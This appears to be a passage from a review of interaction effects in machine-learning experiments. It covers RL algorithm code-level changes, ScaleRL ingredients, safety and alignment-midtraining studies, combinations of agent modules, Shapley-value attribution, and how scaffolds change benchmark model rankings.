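On Humanoid, the usual comparison gives only PPO the code-level changes, and PPO beats TRPO by 806 to 586. When neither algorithm has the changes, PPO leads by only 88 points (674 to 586), and when both have them, TRPO leads by 224 (1030 to 806). The changes add 132 points to PPO and 444 to TRPO, so the interaction is 132 − 444 = −312. On Walker2d the interaction is +298, so the changes help PPO more there. Testing on only one of these tasks would therefore not show which algorithm benefits more in general.

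Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the code-level changes matter more than the choice of algorithm, and on all three tasks the largest effect of the changes is bigger than the largest effect of the algorithm. They also write that the algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant impact once the use of the changes is fixed. That is harder to accept for Humanoid, where the 95 percent confidence intervals with the changes are far apart (785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1083 for TRPO). However, the improved TRPO had some advantages, because the team searched for its best set of changes and added a schedule for the size of its updates, while PPO used the standard set.

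### Ingredients that stop mattering in the full recipe

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) developed ScaleRL, a recipe for training language models to reason. They first changed one ingredient at a time in a baseline recipe, then combined the best options and removed them one at a time from the combined recipe. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

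Since some recipes learn quickly but stop improving early, they fitted a curve to each run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half its total gain, and a larger B means a steeper rise. Three runs of the full recipe gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, so the team treats differences within 0.02 as noise.

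The program that generates the model's answers and the one that updates its weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. One ingredient reduces this mismatch by computing the logits with 32-bit numbers in both programs. Adding it to the baseline recipe raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing it from the full recipe changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error, as was true of every leave-one-out run.

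The full recipe's ceiling is also 0.61. If we treat everything else in ScaleRL as a single component, the ceilings are 0.52 with neither, 0.61 with the 32-bit fix alone, about 0.61 with the rest alone and 0.61 with both. This is almost the same pattern as in the search tool and encyclopedia example, with an interaction of about −0.09. These figures are less exact than they appear, for two reasons. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling is a longer extrapolation than the full recipe's. The baseline also already included one ScaleRL ingredient, a faster way of passing data between the two programs.

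The choice of training objective (the formula that turns rewards into updates) gave a similar result. Replacing DAPO with CISPO raised the baseline's ceiling by a large margin, but putting DAPO back into the full recipe gave a ceiling similar to CISPO's. When the team removed either CISPO or the 32-bit fix, the other was still in place. They report that the fix provides large gains with objectives like DAPO by reducing numerical instability. Perhaps each makes up for the absence of the other, as the name-movers and their backups do in GPT-2 small. Removing both would test this, but the team reports only single removals, each of which used 16,000 GPU-hours.

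Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping both ingredients, even though a developer who looked only at the ceilings might drop them, because an ingredient that looks redundant in one recipe can provide decisive stability in another setting. They tested this for the 32-bit fix by removing it when training Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and the version with the fix did better. They point out that CISPO learns more efficiently than DAPO in the full recipe (B is 2.01 compared with 1.77). CISPO is also easier to tune. Changing its clipping setting from 4 to 5 or 8 made no significant difference, whereas DAPO's clipping setting affects the ceiling.

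These are good reasons to keep the ingredients, although the Scout result comes from a single comparison. The margin of error is another reason, because an ingredient that raised the ceiling by 0.01 would look useless in a leave-one-out test. A developer who removed five such ingredients would lose 0.05 even if they didn't interact.

### Safety training

The studies discussed so far are about capabilities. Fewer studies have varied the ingredients of safety training together, and most of those are small, but they also find interactions.

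*MCP Safety Training* (2025) combined two methods for getting models to refuse attacks that look like harmless requests to use a tool. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. RAG-Pref adds preference examples to the prompt when the model is in use. Averaged over the models, the strict refusal rate was 6.7 percent with DPO, 12.2 percent with RAG-Pref and 24.1 percent with both. The interaction is 24.1 − 6.7 − 12.2 plus the refusal rate with neither method. That rate can't be negative, so the interaction is at least +5.2 percentage points, which makes the two methods synergistic on this scale.

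Safety training methods can also correct each other's side effects. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained on examples of good refusals in Hausa also refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0 percent, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. Testing the first stage alone would not have shown that adding the second largely removes this problem. However, DPO doesn't reward fluent Hausa, only choosing the right response, so the combined model didn't keep the fluency it had learned in the first stage.

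A larger set of experiments concerns alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about how an AI should behave before they teach it to follow instructions. The effect of these documents depends on later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that, before any further training, adding such documents late changed a model's behaviour most. After further training, the version that had seen them throughout pretraining did best, giving misaligned answers 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the version that saw them only at the end.

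OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used documents from that study and found that their effects tended to fade once reinforcement learning had taught a model to reason. The team left out the usual safety training because it could "compound or interfere" with midtraining and make the results harder to interpret. That makes sense for isolating the effect of the documents, but it means the experiment can't measure how midtraining and safety training interact, which a developer who plans to use both needs to know.

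Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied two training stages together. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. Some models read up to 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, while control models read unrelated text. The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example decisions. In the ambiguous examples, the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. The test used cases where the two conflicted. The table gives the percentage of decisions that followed the charter, first for the control and then for the model that had read about the charter-following AIs.

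| Fine-tuning examples | GLM-4.5-Air | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 37 → 90 | 43 → 75 | 22 → 65 |
| 2% favour the charter | 77 → 92 | 85 → 91 | 65 → 88 |
| 2% favour the lowest price | 5 → 13 | 10 → 5 | 8 → 9 |
| All favour the charter | 98 → 98 | 96 → 98 | 98 → 98 |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the three models, midtraining adds 53, 15, 8 or 0 percentage points depending on the fine-tuning data. A researcher who tested only one kind of data could report that midtraining works very well or that it does nothing. The zero is partly because the control already follows the charter 98 percent of the time, which leaves little room to improve. But that doesn't explain the third row, where there is plenty of room. Just 164 examples that favoured the lowest price cancelled most of the documents' effect.

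The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because most cells come from a single training run. Four Gemma 27B controls trained on different amounts of unrelated text followed the charter in 26 to 43 percent of cases after ambiguous fine-tuning, so a difference of 8 points could easily be noise. The gain of 15 points in the second row is probably inflated, because 11 percent of the GLM control's answers were unreadable. In all three models, the gain is large with ambiguous examples and nearly disappears when 2 percent of the examples favour the lowest price.

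Midtraining can also seem useless on one test and helpful on another. When every fine-tuning example favoured the charter, midtraining added nothing for the rules those examples demonstrated. But two of the charter's seven rules appeared only in the midtraining documents. On cases that depended on those two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19 to 53 percent, and Gemma 27B's from 26 to 37 percent. Part of this gain came from worked examples of the two rules in the documents, and the gain shrank when the team replaced those examples with descriptions.

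## Do agent modules that help alone still help together?

Agent modules are easier to combine than training ingredients, because developers can switch them on and off around a finished model. Liu ran all 32 combinations of five modules with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each module is a short block of instructions in the prompt. The planning block is an instruction to plan the search before acting. The memory block is an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts, not a separate store. The tools block describes three commands, for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.

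Liu gave each agent up to four steps on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several sources, and on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The HotpotQA score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer. Liu repeated some of the HotpotQA combinations with ten random seeds, and ran all 32 once with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

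| Modules | 8B, first run | 8B, average of ten runs | 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tools, structured reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| All except memory | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

In the first 8B run, none of the 15 agents that combined tools with other modules did as well as tools alone. With the 70B model, 14 of the 15 did better than tools alone, so the reversal in reflection's effect between the two models is part of a wider pattern. The results also depend on the task. On GSM8K, the 8B model scored 0.22 with tools alone and 0.43 with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding planning to the other four modules lowered its accuracy from 0.42 to 0.24.

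Liu also tried eight combinations with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found almost no differences. Scores ranged from 0.395 to 0.398, with 0.396 for tools alone and 0.398 for all five modules. Liu suggests that interference fades as models become more capable. But the 70B Llama reached 0.441 on the same test, so Haiku is not at the test's ceiling and isn't clearly the more capable model on these questions. Liu also reports that adding memory lowered Haiku's score by 5 percent in one combination. That would be a drop of about 0.02, which is inconsistent with scores that span only 0.003.

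### Averaging over every order

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) uses the cumulative version of add-one-in, adding tools, then text memory, then image memory, so each module's credit depends on its place in the order. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging a module's contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

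Here n is the number of modules, v is the score, and the sum runs over every set S of modules that leaves out module i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i, and the second is the change in score from adding i to S. With five modules, adding i to the bare model gets one fifth of the total weight, and so does adding it to the other four modules together. The other 14 sets share the remaining three fifths.

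In the search-and-encyclopedia example, the two modules can be added in either order. Search adds 30 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 15. The encyclopedia's is also 15, and the two values sum to 30, the joint improvement. Shapley values always sum to the difference in score between the full system and the bare one, while add-one-in and leave-one-out results generally do not.

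| Module | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These are Liu's values for the 8B model. The GSM8K column sums to 0.240, the full agent's score, so the bare model must have scored zero. It would score zero even if it can do the arithmetic, because an agent without the tools block has no command for submitting its answer. Liu acknowledges that this accounts for some of the value credited to tools.

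Planning and reflection both have small values on HotpotQA, but the two modules behave very differently. Planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 sets to which Liu could add it. Reflection's effect ranged from −0.072, when added to tools alone, to +0.107, when added to planning, tools and structured reasoning, and its gains and losses nearly cancel in the average. A developer who already has a set of modules needs to know what reflection adds to that set, which the average doesn't show.

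The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a score for every combination. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. *SkillShapley* (2026) extends the method to the individual steps of an agent's written procedures. It has to limit how many combinations it tests, because each one requires another run of the agent.

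### A good fit that hides the close decisions

Liu also fitted a formula in which each module changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever other modules are present. It explains 92 percent of the variance in the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for each pair of modules improves the fit slightly but makes the formula worse at predicting combinations it was not fitted to. Liu concludes that developers can assess modules independently, but also warns that no ranking of modules can be reliable in general, because a module that hurts one combination can help another.

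Both statements can hold because the difference between having tools and not having them accounts for 86 percent of the variance. Agents with tools average 0.204, and agents without them average 0.043. The separate effects of the other four modules add about 5 percentage points, which leaves 8 for interactions and noise. But few developers need an experiment to decide whether a research agent should be able to search. They are more likely to be choosing among the 16 agents with tools, where the separate effects of these four modules explain only 37 percent of the variance.

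The other 63 percent can't simply be attributed to interactions, however, because the 16 scores vary about as much as a single agent's score does from one run to the next (a standard deviation of 0.040, compared with 0.027 to 0.049). The agent with everything except memory came third in the first run, but it has the lowest average of the eleven agents for which Liu lists ten-run results. This agent also accounts for reflection's largest benefit. Adding reflection to planning, tools and structured reasoning raised the score by 0.107 in the first run, but it lowered the ten-run average by 0.011.

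Some interactions may persist when experiments are repeated. Averaged over ten runs, structured reasoning lowers the score by 0.041 when added to tools and planning, but raises it by 0.027 when added to tools and reflection. This change of sign needs a formal test.

### Why some smaller set nearly always wins

Liu finds that in every setting, some smaller set of modules matches or beats the full agent. Chance makes this very likely even if the extra modules do no harm. Suppose the 16 agents with tools were all equally good and their scores differed only through independent random errors. The full agent would come first in only one of 16 experiments on average. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of the other 15 agents would beat it by about 0.07 on average. The actual lead was 0.074 in the first 8B run and 0.069 in the 70B run, so neither run is good evidence against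 the full agent.

The remedy is to choose the winner in one run and test it in others. Liu's repeated runs of the 8B model allow this. When Liu left out the run in which tools alone had come first, the tools-only agent still beat the full agent over the other nine (p = 0.046). Of the ten larger agents with repeated runs, six did worse than the tools-only agent at the 5 percent level, but only two of these results remain significant after Holm's correction for ten comparisons. So there is reasonable evidence that the full set of modules hurts this small model on this task, but much less evidence for any exact ranking of the sets in between.

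On GSM8K, the best agent leads by 0.19. With 100 questions, picking the best of many candidates would usually produce a lead of about 0.09 by chance alone. Liu reports p = 0.010 for this comparison, but that value isn't corrected for the selection, and the experiment has only one seed.

Two of Liu's other arguments are weaker. One is about diminishing returns, meaning that a module should add less to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Liu found the opposite in 183 of 325 comparisons (56 percent), with a confidence interval of 43 to 66 percent. If each module always added the same amount, random errors would produce a rate of about 50 percent, and Liu accepts that the observed rate doesn't differ from chance. Liu relies instead on the ratio between the two improvements, which has a median of 0.52. But when improvements are small, random errors alone can push that median below 1.

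Liu's own results contradict the other argument, that developers can't find the best GSM8K agent by adding one module at a time because adding any single module to tools lowers the score. Adding reflection to tools raises accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best score of all. Developers adding one module at a time would therefore have found the best agent.

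The modules' wording also matters. When Liu paraphrased the instructions in three ways, the agent with only tools beat the full agent each time, by 3, 20 and 13 percent. But the rankings of six agents agreed only weakly between versions, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. Liu also tried to rule out prompt length as the cause of interference by replacing the modules with meaningless text of equal length. Those agents scored about 0.03, like agents without tools, which suggests that the padding had replaced the tools too. A better control would add padding to an agent that keeps its tools.

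### Facts that the agent ignored

Average scores can't explain why two modules interfere. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026) traced one conflict to a particular step. Claude Haiku 3.5 got five attempts at each of 51 questions about a database, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Between attempts, a stronger model could extract facts about the database, write a reflection on what had gone wrong, or do both.

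| Memory | Questions solved | Later attempts that skip listing the tables | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 4% | 6.1 |
| Facts | 47.1% | 77% | 4.9 |
| Reflection | 58.8% | 5% | 6.4 |
| Both | 52.9% | 20% | 5.9 |

With facts alone, the agent usually skipped listing the database's tables first because it already knew which table to use, but with both kinds of memory it usually listed them anyway. The interaction is 20 − 77 − 5 + 4 = −58 percentage points.

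One question asked for the notes on a match decided in a certain way. The facts named the right table, but the reflection contained a numbered plan that began with listing all tables. The agent followed the plan and listed the tables in four of its five attempts. With facts alone, it had listed them only in the first attempt. Li and Tao conclude that an explicit plan overrides a shortcut that the facts only imply. If they are right, rewording the plan might remove the conflict, but an experiment that only switches the modules on and off could not show this.

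The evidence for a loss of accuracy is much weaker. With both modules, the agent answered three fewer of the 51 questions correctly than with reflection alone, and one fewer of 49 on a second set. The share of attempts that skipped the needless step again fell sharply on that second set, from 70 to 23 percent.

Li and Tao also tested whether reflection's benefit depends on how the agent searches for an answer. They compared independent attempts with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of steps and spends more time on the promising ones. On the 51 questions, reflection's benefit was statistically significant only with tree search, but significance in only one setting doesn't establish an interaction. With reflection, the agent solved five more questions using independent attempts and six more using tree search, a difference of one question. The evidence for an interaction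 is stronger on a set of 69 harder questions, where the agent solved one more question with reflection using independent attempts and eight more using tree search.

### One memory, four ways of reasoning

Liu's modules are either on or off, but developers also choose between versions of a module. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a framework for swapping one version for another without changing the rest of the agent. They applied it to embodied agents, which act in simulated physical environments. In their main test, DeliveryBench, the agent is a food courier who must choose orders, travel around a city and keep a scooter charged. The score is hourly profit in dollars.

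The basic memory shows the agent a record of its recent steps. MemoryBank also keeps summaries and general lessons, such as not accepting a long delivery on a low battery. Chen and colleagues replaced the basic memory with MemoryBank in two open models from the Qwen3.5 family, and profit changed as follows.

| Reasoning method | 27B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between reasoning and acting (ReAct) | 18.57 → 34.70 | 12.64 → 7.49 |
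| Reason step by step before acting | 25.62 → 41.71 | 12.62 → 19.48 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | 19.42 → 34.73 | 20.91 → 15.69 |
| Debate among several copies of the model | 26.38 → 33.99 | 23.98 → 26.94 |

MemoryBank helps the larger model with every reasoning method. In the smaller model it helps with two methods and hurts with two, so a developer who tested it only with ReAct would reject it even though it helps with step-by-step reasoning. Each figure averages only three runs, so the smaller changes may be noise.

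With GPT-5 mini, MemoryBank raised ReAct's profit from 8.54 to 30.67. The appendix gives very different figures for the same agents, but its profit column is identical to the one for the 9B Qwen model, so that column is probably a copying error.

Chen and colleagues also describe reflection as a general-purpose correction layer, but their results don't support this for every model. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises each decision, cut the ReAct agent's profit from 31.53 to 15.87 with Gemini 3 Flash. Their findings on memory don't carry over to every environment either. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, MemoryBank lowered the 27B model's success with step-by-step reasoning from five of ten tasks to two, though with so few tasks this is suggestive at most.

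Training can also change a module's effect. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliveries in two ways. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model received the ordinary record of its steps. With SUPO, it also had to summarise its history every eight actions and work from the summary. The team then compared the basic memory with DynamicCheatsheet, which keeps a short list of useful strategies, using ReAct in both cases.

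| Training | Basic memory | DynamicCheatsheet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.89 | −2.89 |
| GRPO | 5.62 | 5.02 | −0.60 |
| SUPO | 5.83 | 8.27 | +2.44 |

The two training methods look almost equally good with the basic memory, and DynamicCheatsheet looks harmful without training. Only the combination of SUPO and DynamicCheatsheet shows a benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that practising with summaries prepares a model to use structured memory, and they recommend training models with the scaffold they will use in deployment. Liu instead switched modules on around an already trained model, which doesn't show how much a module would help a model trained with it. Similarly, ablating a frozen network doesn't show what a retrained one would need.

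### Longer tasks and newer models

Liu's four-step limit gives planning and memory little opportunity to help. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 300 steps on real software problems. Its planning module keeps a written plan and shows it to the model at every turn. On 500 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, this module raised the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest of the four models tested, from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. With a plan, 28 percent of this model's runs ended before it had edited a file, down from 69 percent without one.

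In the 550-billion-parameter version, planning lowered the success rate slightly, from 67.8 to 65.8 percent, but cut the cost per task by about 30 percent, from $3.31 to $2.33. Most of the saving came because the model did less checking after making its edits. A developer who looked only at the success rate would drop the planning module and lose that saving.

Planning hurt the small model in Liu's experiment but nearly doubled the small model's score here. The two planning modules have little in common besides the name, and the tasks differ greatly in length, so neither result settles whether small models benefit from planning.

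The best tools also depend on the model. Fan and colleagues compared purpose-built tools for reading, searching and editing files with a command-line-only interface. The purpose-built tools raised the 30B model's score by 15 percentage points but lowered the 550B model's by 3.6. For a fourth model, Mistral-Medium-3.5, they raised the score by 23.2 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lowered it by 6.7 on a set of only 89 command-line tasks. These are interactions between a module and a model or task. Fan and colleagues changed planning and tools separately, around one default setting, and ran each task once. They say a full factorial experiment is still needed to find out whether the effects hold in other combinations.

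Other recent results conflict with Liu's claim that the full set is never uniquely best. In *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026), removing any one of three modules lowered success in all six test settings. On one navigation test, removing the module that predicts the consequences of actions lowered success from 64.0 to 37.3 percent. *Harness^2* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash and a scaffold that an automated process had already improved. The average score was 80.8 with the full scaffold, 79.3 without the prompt changes, 75.5 without the stored skills and 72.4 with the original scaffold. The paper notes that this doesn't establish additive effects. The parts could also be expected to help, because they come from a scaffold that had already been improved. Experiments that remove several parts together, which would show how the parts interact, are less common. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) includes some,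 but ran each reduced scaffold only once.

Stronger models may need fewer modules. The survey *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that a deliberately minimal agent reaches about 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, while a more elaborate scaffold built by an automated process reached 71.9 percent. It treats the idea as a hypothesis because nobody had compared the systems under controlled conditions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of how a module can become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Anthropic warns that such fixes rely on assumptions about what a model can't do, which can become outdated as models improve.

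None of these studies ran every combination of modules on one of the strongest models of late 2026. Haiku's flat scores come from eight combinations, one run and tasks of at most four steps, so they can't show whether modules would interfere in a much stronger model that works for hours.

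## Do model rankings survive a change of scaffold?

In Liu's experiments, reflection lowered the small Llama model's score and raised the large one's, so the gap between two models can depend on the modules around them. Agent benchmarks usually run every model in one scaffold and attribute the differences in score to the models, which makes them one-at-a-time experiments where only the model changes.

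Suppose a benchmark runs models A and B in one scaffold, and someone later repeats it in another. The table gives two possible results for the second scaffold.

| Model | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2, equal gains | Scaffold 2, unequal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 52 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 60 |

If the second scaffold adds 10 points to both models, A still leads by 5, and it is reasonable to credit the lead to the model. But if it adds 2 points to A and 15 to B, B leads by 8. The order reverses because the interaction, 13 points, is larger than A's original lead. Such reversals are most likely between closely matched models, which are common at the top of a leaderboard.

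A simpler mistake is to compare models using scores from different scaffolds. In the case with equal gains, comparing A's 50 in the first scaffold with B's 55 in the second puts B ahead, although A is better in both. Readers of public leaderboards can easily make this mistake. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that scaffold to Claude Code. Scores from different scaffolds are therefore useless for ranking those six models. These results don't show whether the order would change if all six moved to Claude Code, since they might all gain about as much.

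### What cancels in a ranking

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this question, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs many models in several scaffolds, and 13 come from a collection called the Harbor Index. The HAL data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

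They used generalizability theory, a framework that Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972 for behavioural measurements. It splits the variation in scores among the conditions of measurement and their interactions. Here, the log-odds that an agent solves a task are a sum of terms for the task, the model, the scaffold and each combination of these. When two models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, everything they share drops out of the difference between them:

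A − B = (A's general ability − B's general ability) + (A's fit with the scaffold − B's fit with the scaffold)

Similar terms describe how well each model suits the tasks. The scaffold's general advantage cancels out because it raises both scores equally, but the interaction, which is how well each model fits the scaffold, remains.

The next table gives each source's share of the variance in the HAL data, averaged over repeated analyses that each left out one model.

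| Source of variation | Share | Can it change the order of models tested under the same conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty within a benchmark | 32.8% | No |
| Benchmark | 25.9% | No |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | Yes |
| Task × scaffold | 5.2% | No |
| Model | 3.3% | Yes |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 2.6% | No |
| Scaffold | 2.0% | No |
| Benchmark × model | 2.0% | Yes |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 1.4% | Yes |
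| Model × scaffold | 0.9% | Yes |
| Task × model | 0.4% | Yes |

More than two thirds of the variance cancels, so the model's small share need only be compared with the other rows marked "yes". The two rows in which a model's performance depends on the scaffold add up to 2.3 percent, about 70 percent of the model's share. The smallest entries depend on the method of analysis, and in the team's main analysis the task × model share is nearer 4 percent.

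The value in the task × scaffold row is larger than the value in the scaffold row, so a new scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves without changing how many it solves. A developer who looks only at the total score would miss this.

### Why more tasks don't help much

For a single benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability of a model ranking as

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + R/(t × s))

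M is the variance among models, MT is the variance of the model × task interaction, MS is the variance of the model × scaffold interaction, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and uses s scaffolds. The result, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average across all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind.

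Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by t but doesn't change MS/s, so reliability can't exceed M / (M + MS/s) even with unlimited tasks. Across the nine HAL benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153, so MS/s is about 5.5 times M. Doubling the number of scaffolds would halve MS/s and raise the ceiling to about 0.27. That is still poor, but the gain is much larger than any number of added tasks could give.

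| What the ranking is meant to establish | Reliability across the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Which model-scaffold pair is best | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| Which model is best, whatever the scaffold | 0.148 to 0.841 |
| Whether two scaffolds rank the models alike | 0.151 to 0.852 |

The first two rows describe the same data. In a ranking of model-scaffold pairs, a model's fit with its scaffold counts as signal instead of error because it is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. The scaffold's general advantage also counts as signal, although it cancels in a ranking of models. A leaderboard can therefore rank its entries very reliably and still be a poor guide to which models are better.

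The team projects that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Reliability rises because a model's luck with individual benchmarks averages out, but this would not correct for a model that suits the common scaffold unusually well on all of them.

These estimates rest on very few scaffolds. Six of the nine benchmarks have two, and the other three have three. Typically one is a general-purpose scaffold and another was built for that benchmark, so they aren't a random sample of what developers use. Many combinations are also missing. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models appear in only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. We can't tell from one model whether two scaffolds rank models alike, so the estimate there depends far more on statistical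 assumptions than on data. The 95 percent interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. We can be fairly confident that scaffolds agree more on CORE-Bench Hard than on Online-Mind2Web, but we can't say precisely how much they agree on either.

The 13 Harbor Index benchmarks don't fill the gap because they have only three to eight tasks each, so the team used them only to check the conclusion about pooling. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are closely matched, M is small and reliability falls, even if the scaffolds' effects stay the same.

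### Three leaders on one benchmark

Controlled experiments avoid the missing combinations by running every model in every scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires searching the web and reading files. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that gave planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles, and one that wrote a complete plan before using any tools. The table gives the percentage correct on the harder of the two levels. Figures in brackets leave out attempts that a fault in Anthropic's software interface cut short.

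| Model | ReAct | Plan, act and review | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 70 (84) | 66 (82) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 62 (74) | 60 (71) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 43 (51) | 22 (24) |

Whether the ranking survives a change of scaffold depends largely on how we treat attempts hit by a software fault that affected only the Claude models. If we leave those attempts out, each scaffold has a different leader, and Opus's score varies by 28 points. If we count them as failures, all five models rank in the same order in the first two scaffolds, and the third only swaps GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Counting them as failures is unfair to Claude, but leaving them out may inflate its scores, because the fault tended to appear after the software had trimmed a long history, and long attempts may come from harder questions.

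The swap in rank between GPT-5.5 and Gemini doesn't involve the fault, but it could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 leads by 7 correct attempts out of 258 in one scaffold, and Gemini leads by 10 in the other.

The evidence that the scaffolds interact with the models is much stronger. A test for interaction gave a chi-squared value of 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, well above the 15.5 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it allows for the difficulty of each question but otherwise treats an agent's three attempts at it as independent. Dividing by three, which roughly corresponds to counting the three attempts as one, still leaves about 28. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so part of its effect may come from the tools. But the other two shared the same tools, and between them Haiku's score fell 20 points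 while Gemini's rose 11, an interaction of 31 points. Haiku ranks last with both, so even an interaction this large need not change a ranking if the models' scores are far enough apart.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On these harder questions, with faulty attempts excluded, the most capable Claude model was at least as sensitive as the least capable one. GPT-5.5, however, varied by only 6 points.

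### Small gaps and large bills

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
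| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |

Qwen leads in every scaffold, and changing the scaffold moves a model's success rate by at most 8 points. But each task is worth 2 points, and the 95 percent interval for that 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18. The experiment is therefore compatible with no scaffold effect and with one large enough to reorder many leaderboards. Qwen's lead shrinks from 10 points in Goose to 4 in the other scaffolds, so the interaction between model and scaffold amounts to three tasks.

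OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model, a difference far outside the noise. Two systems that look equal on a leaderboard could therefore cost very different amounts to run. Some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few for a model that has to reread its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes, and say that Goose reports only a total.

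### Reversals that a rerun could undo

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Each score is the share of 15 retail tasks that the agent completed in one run.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
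| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
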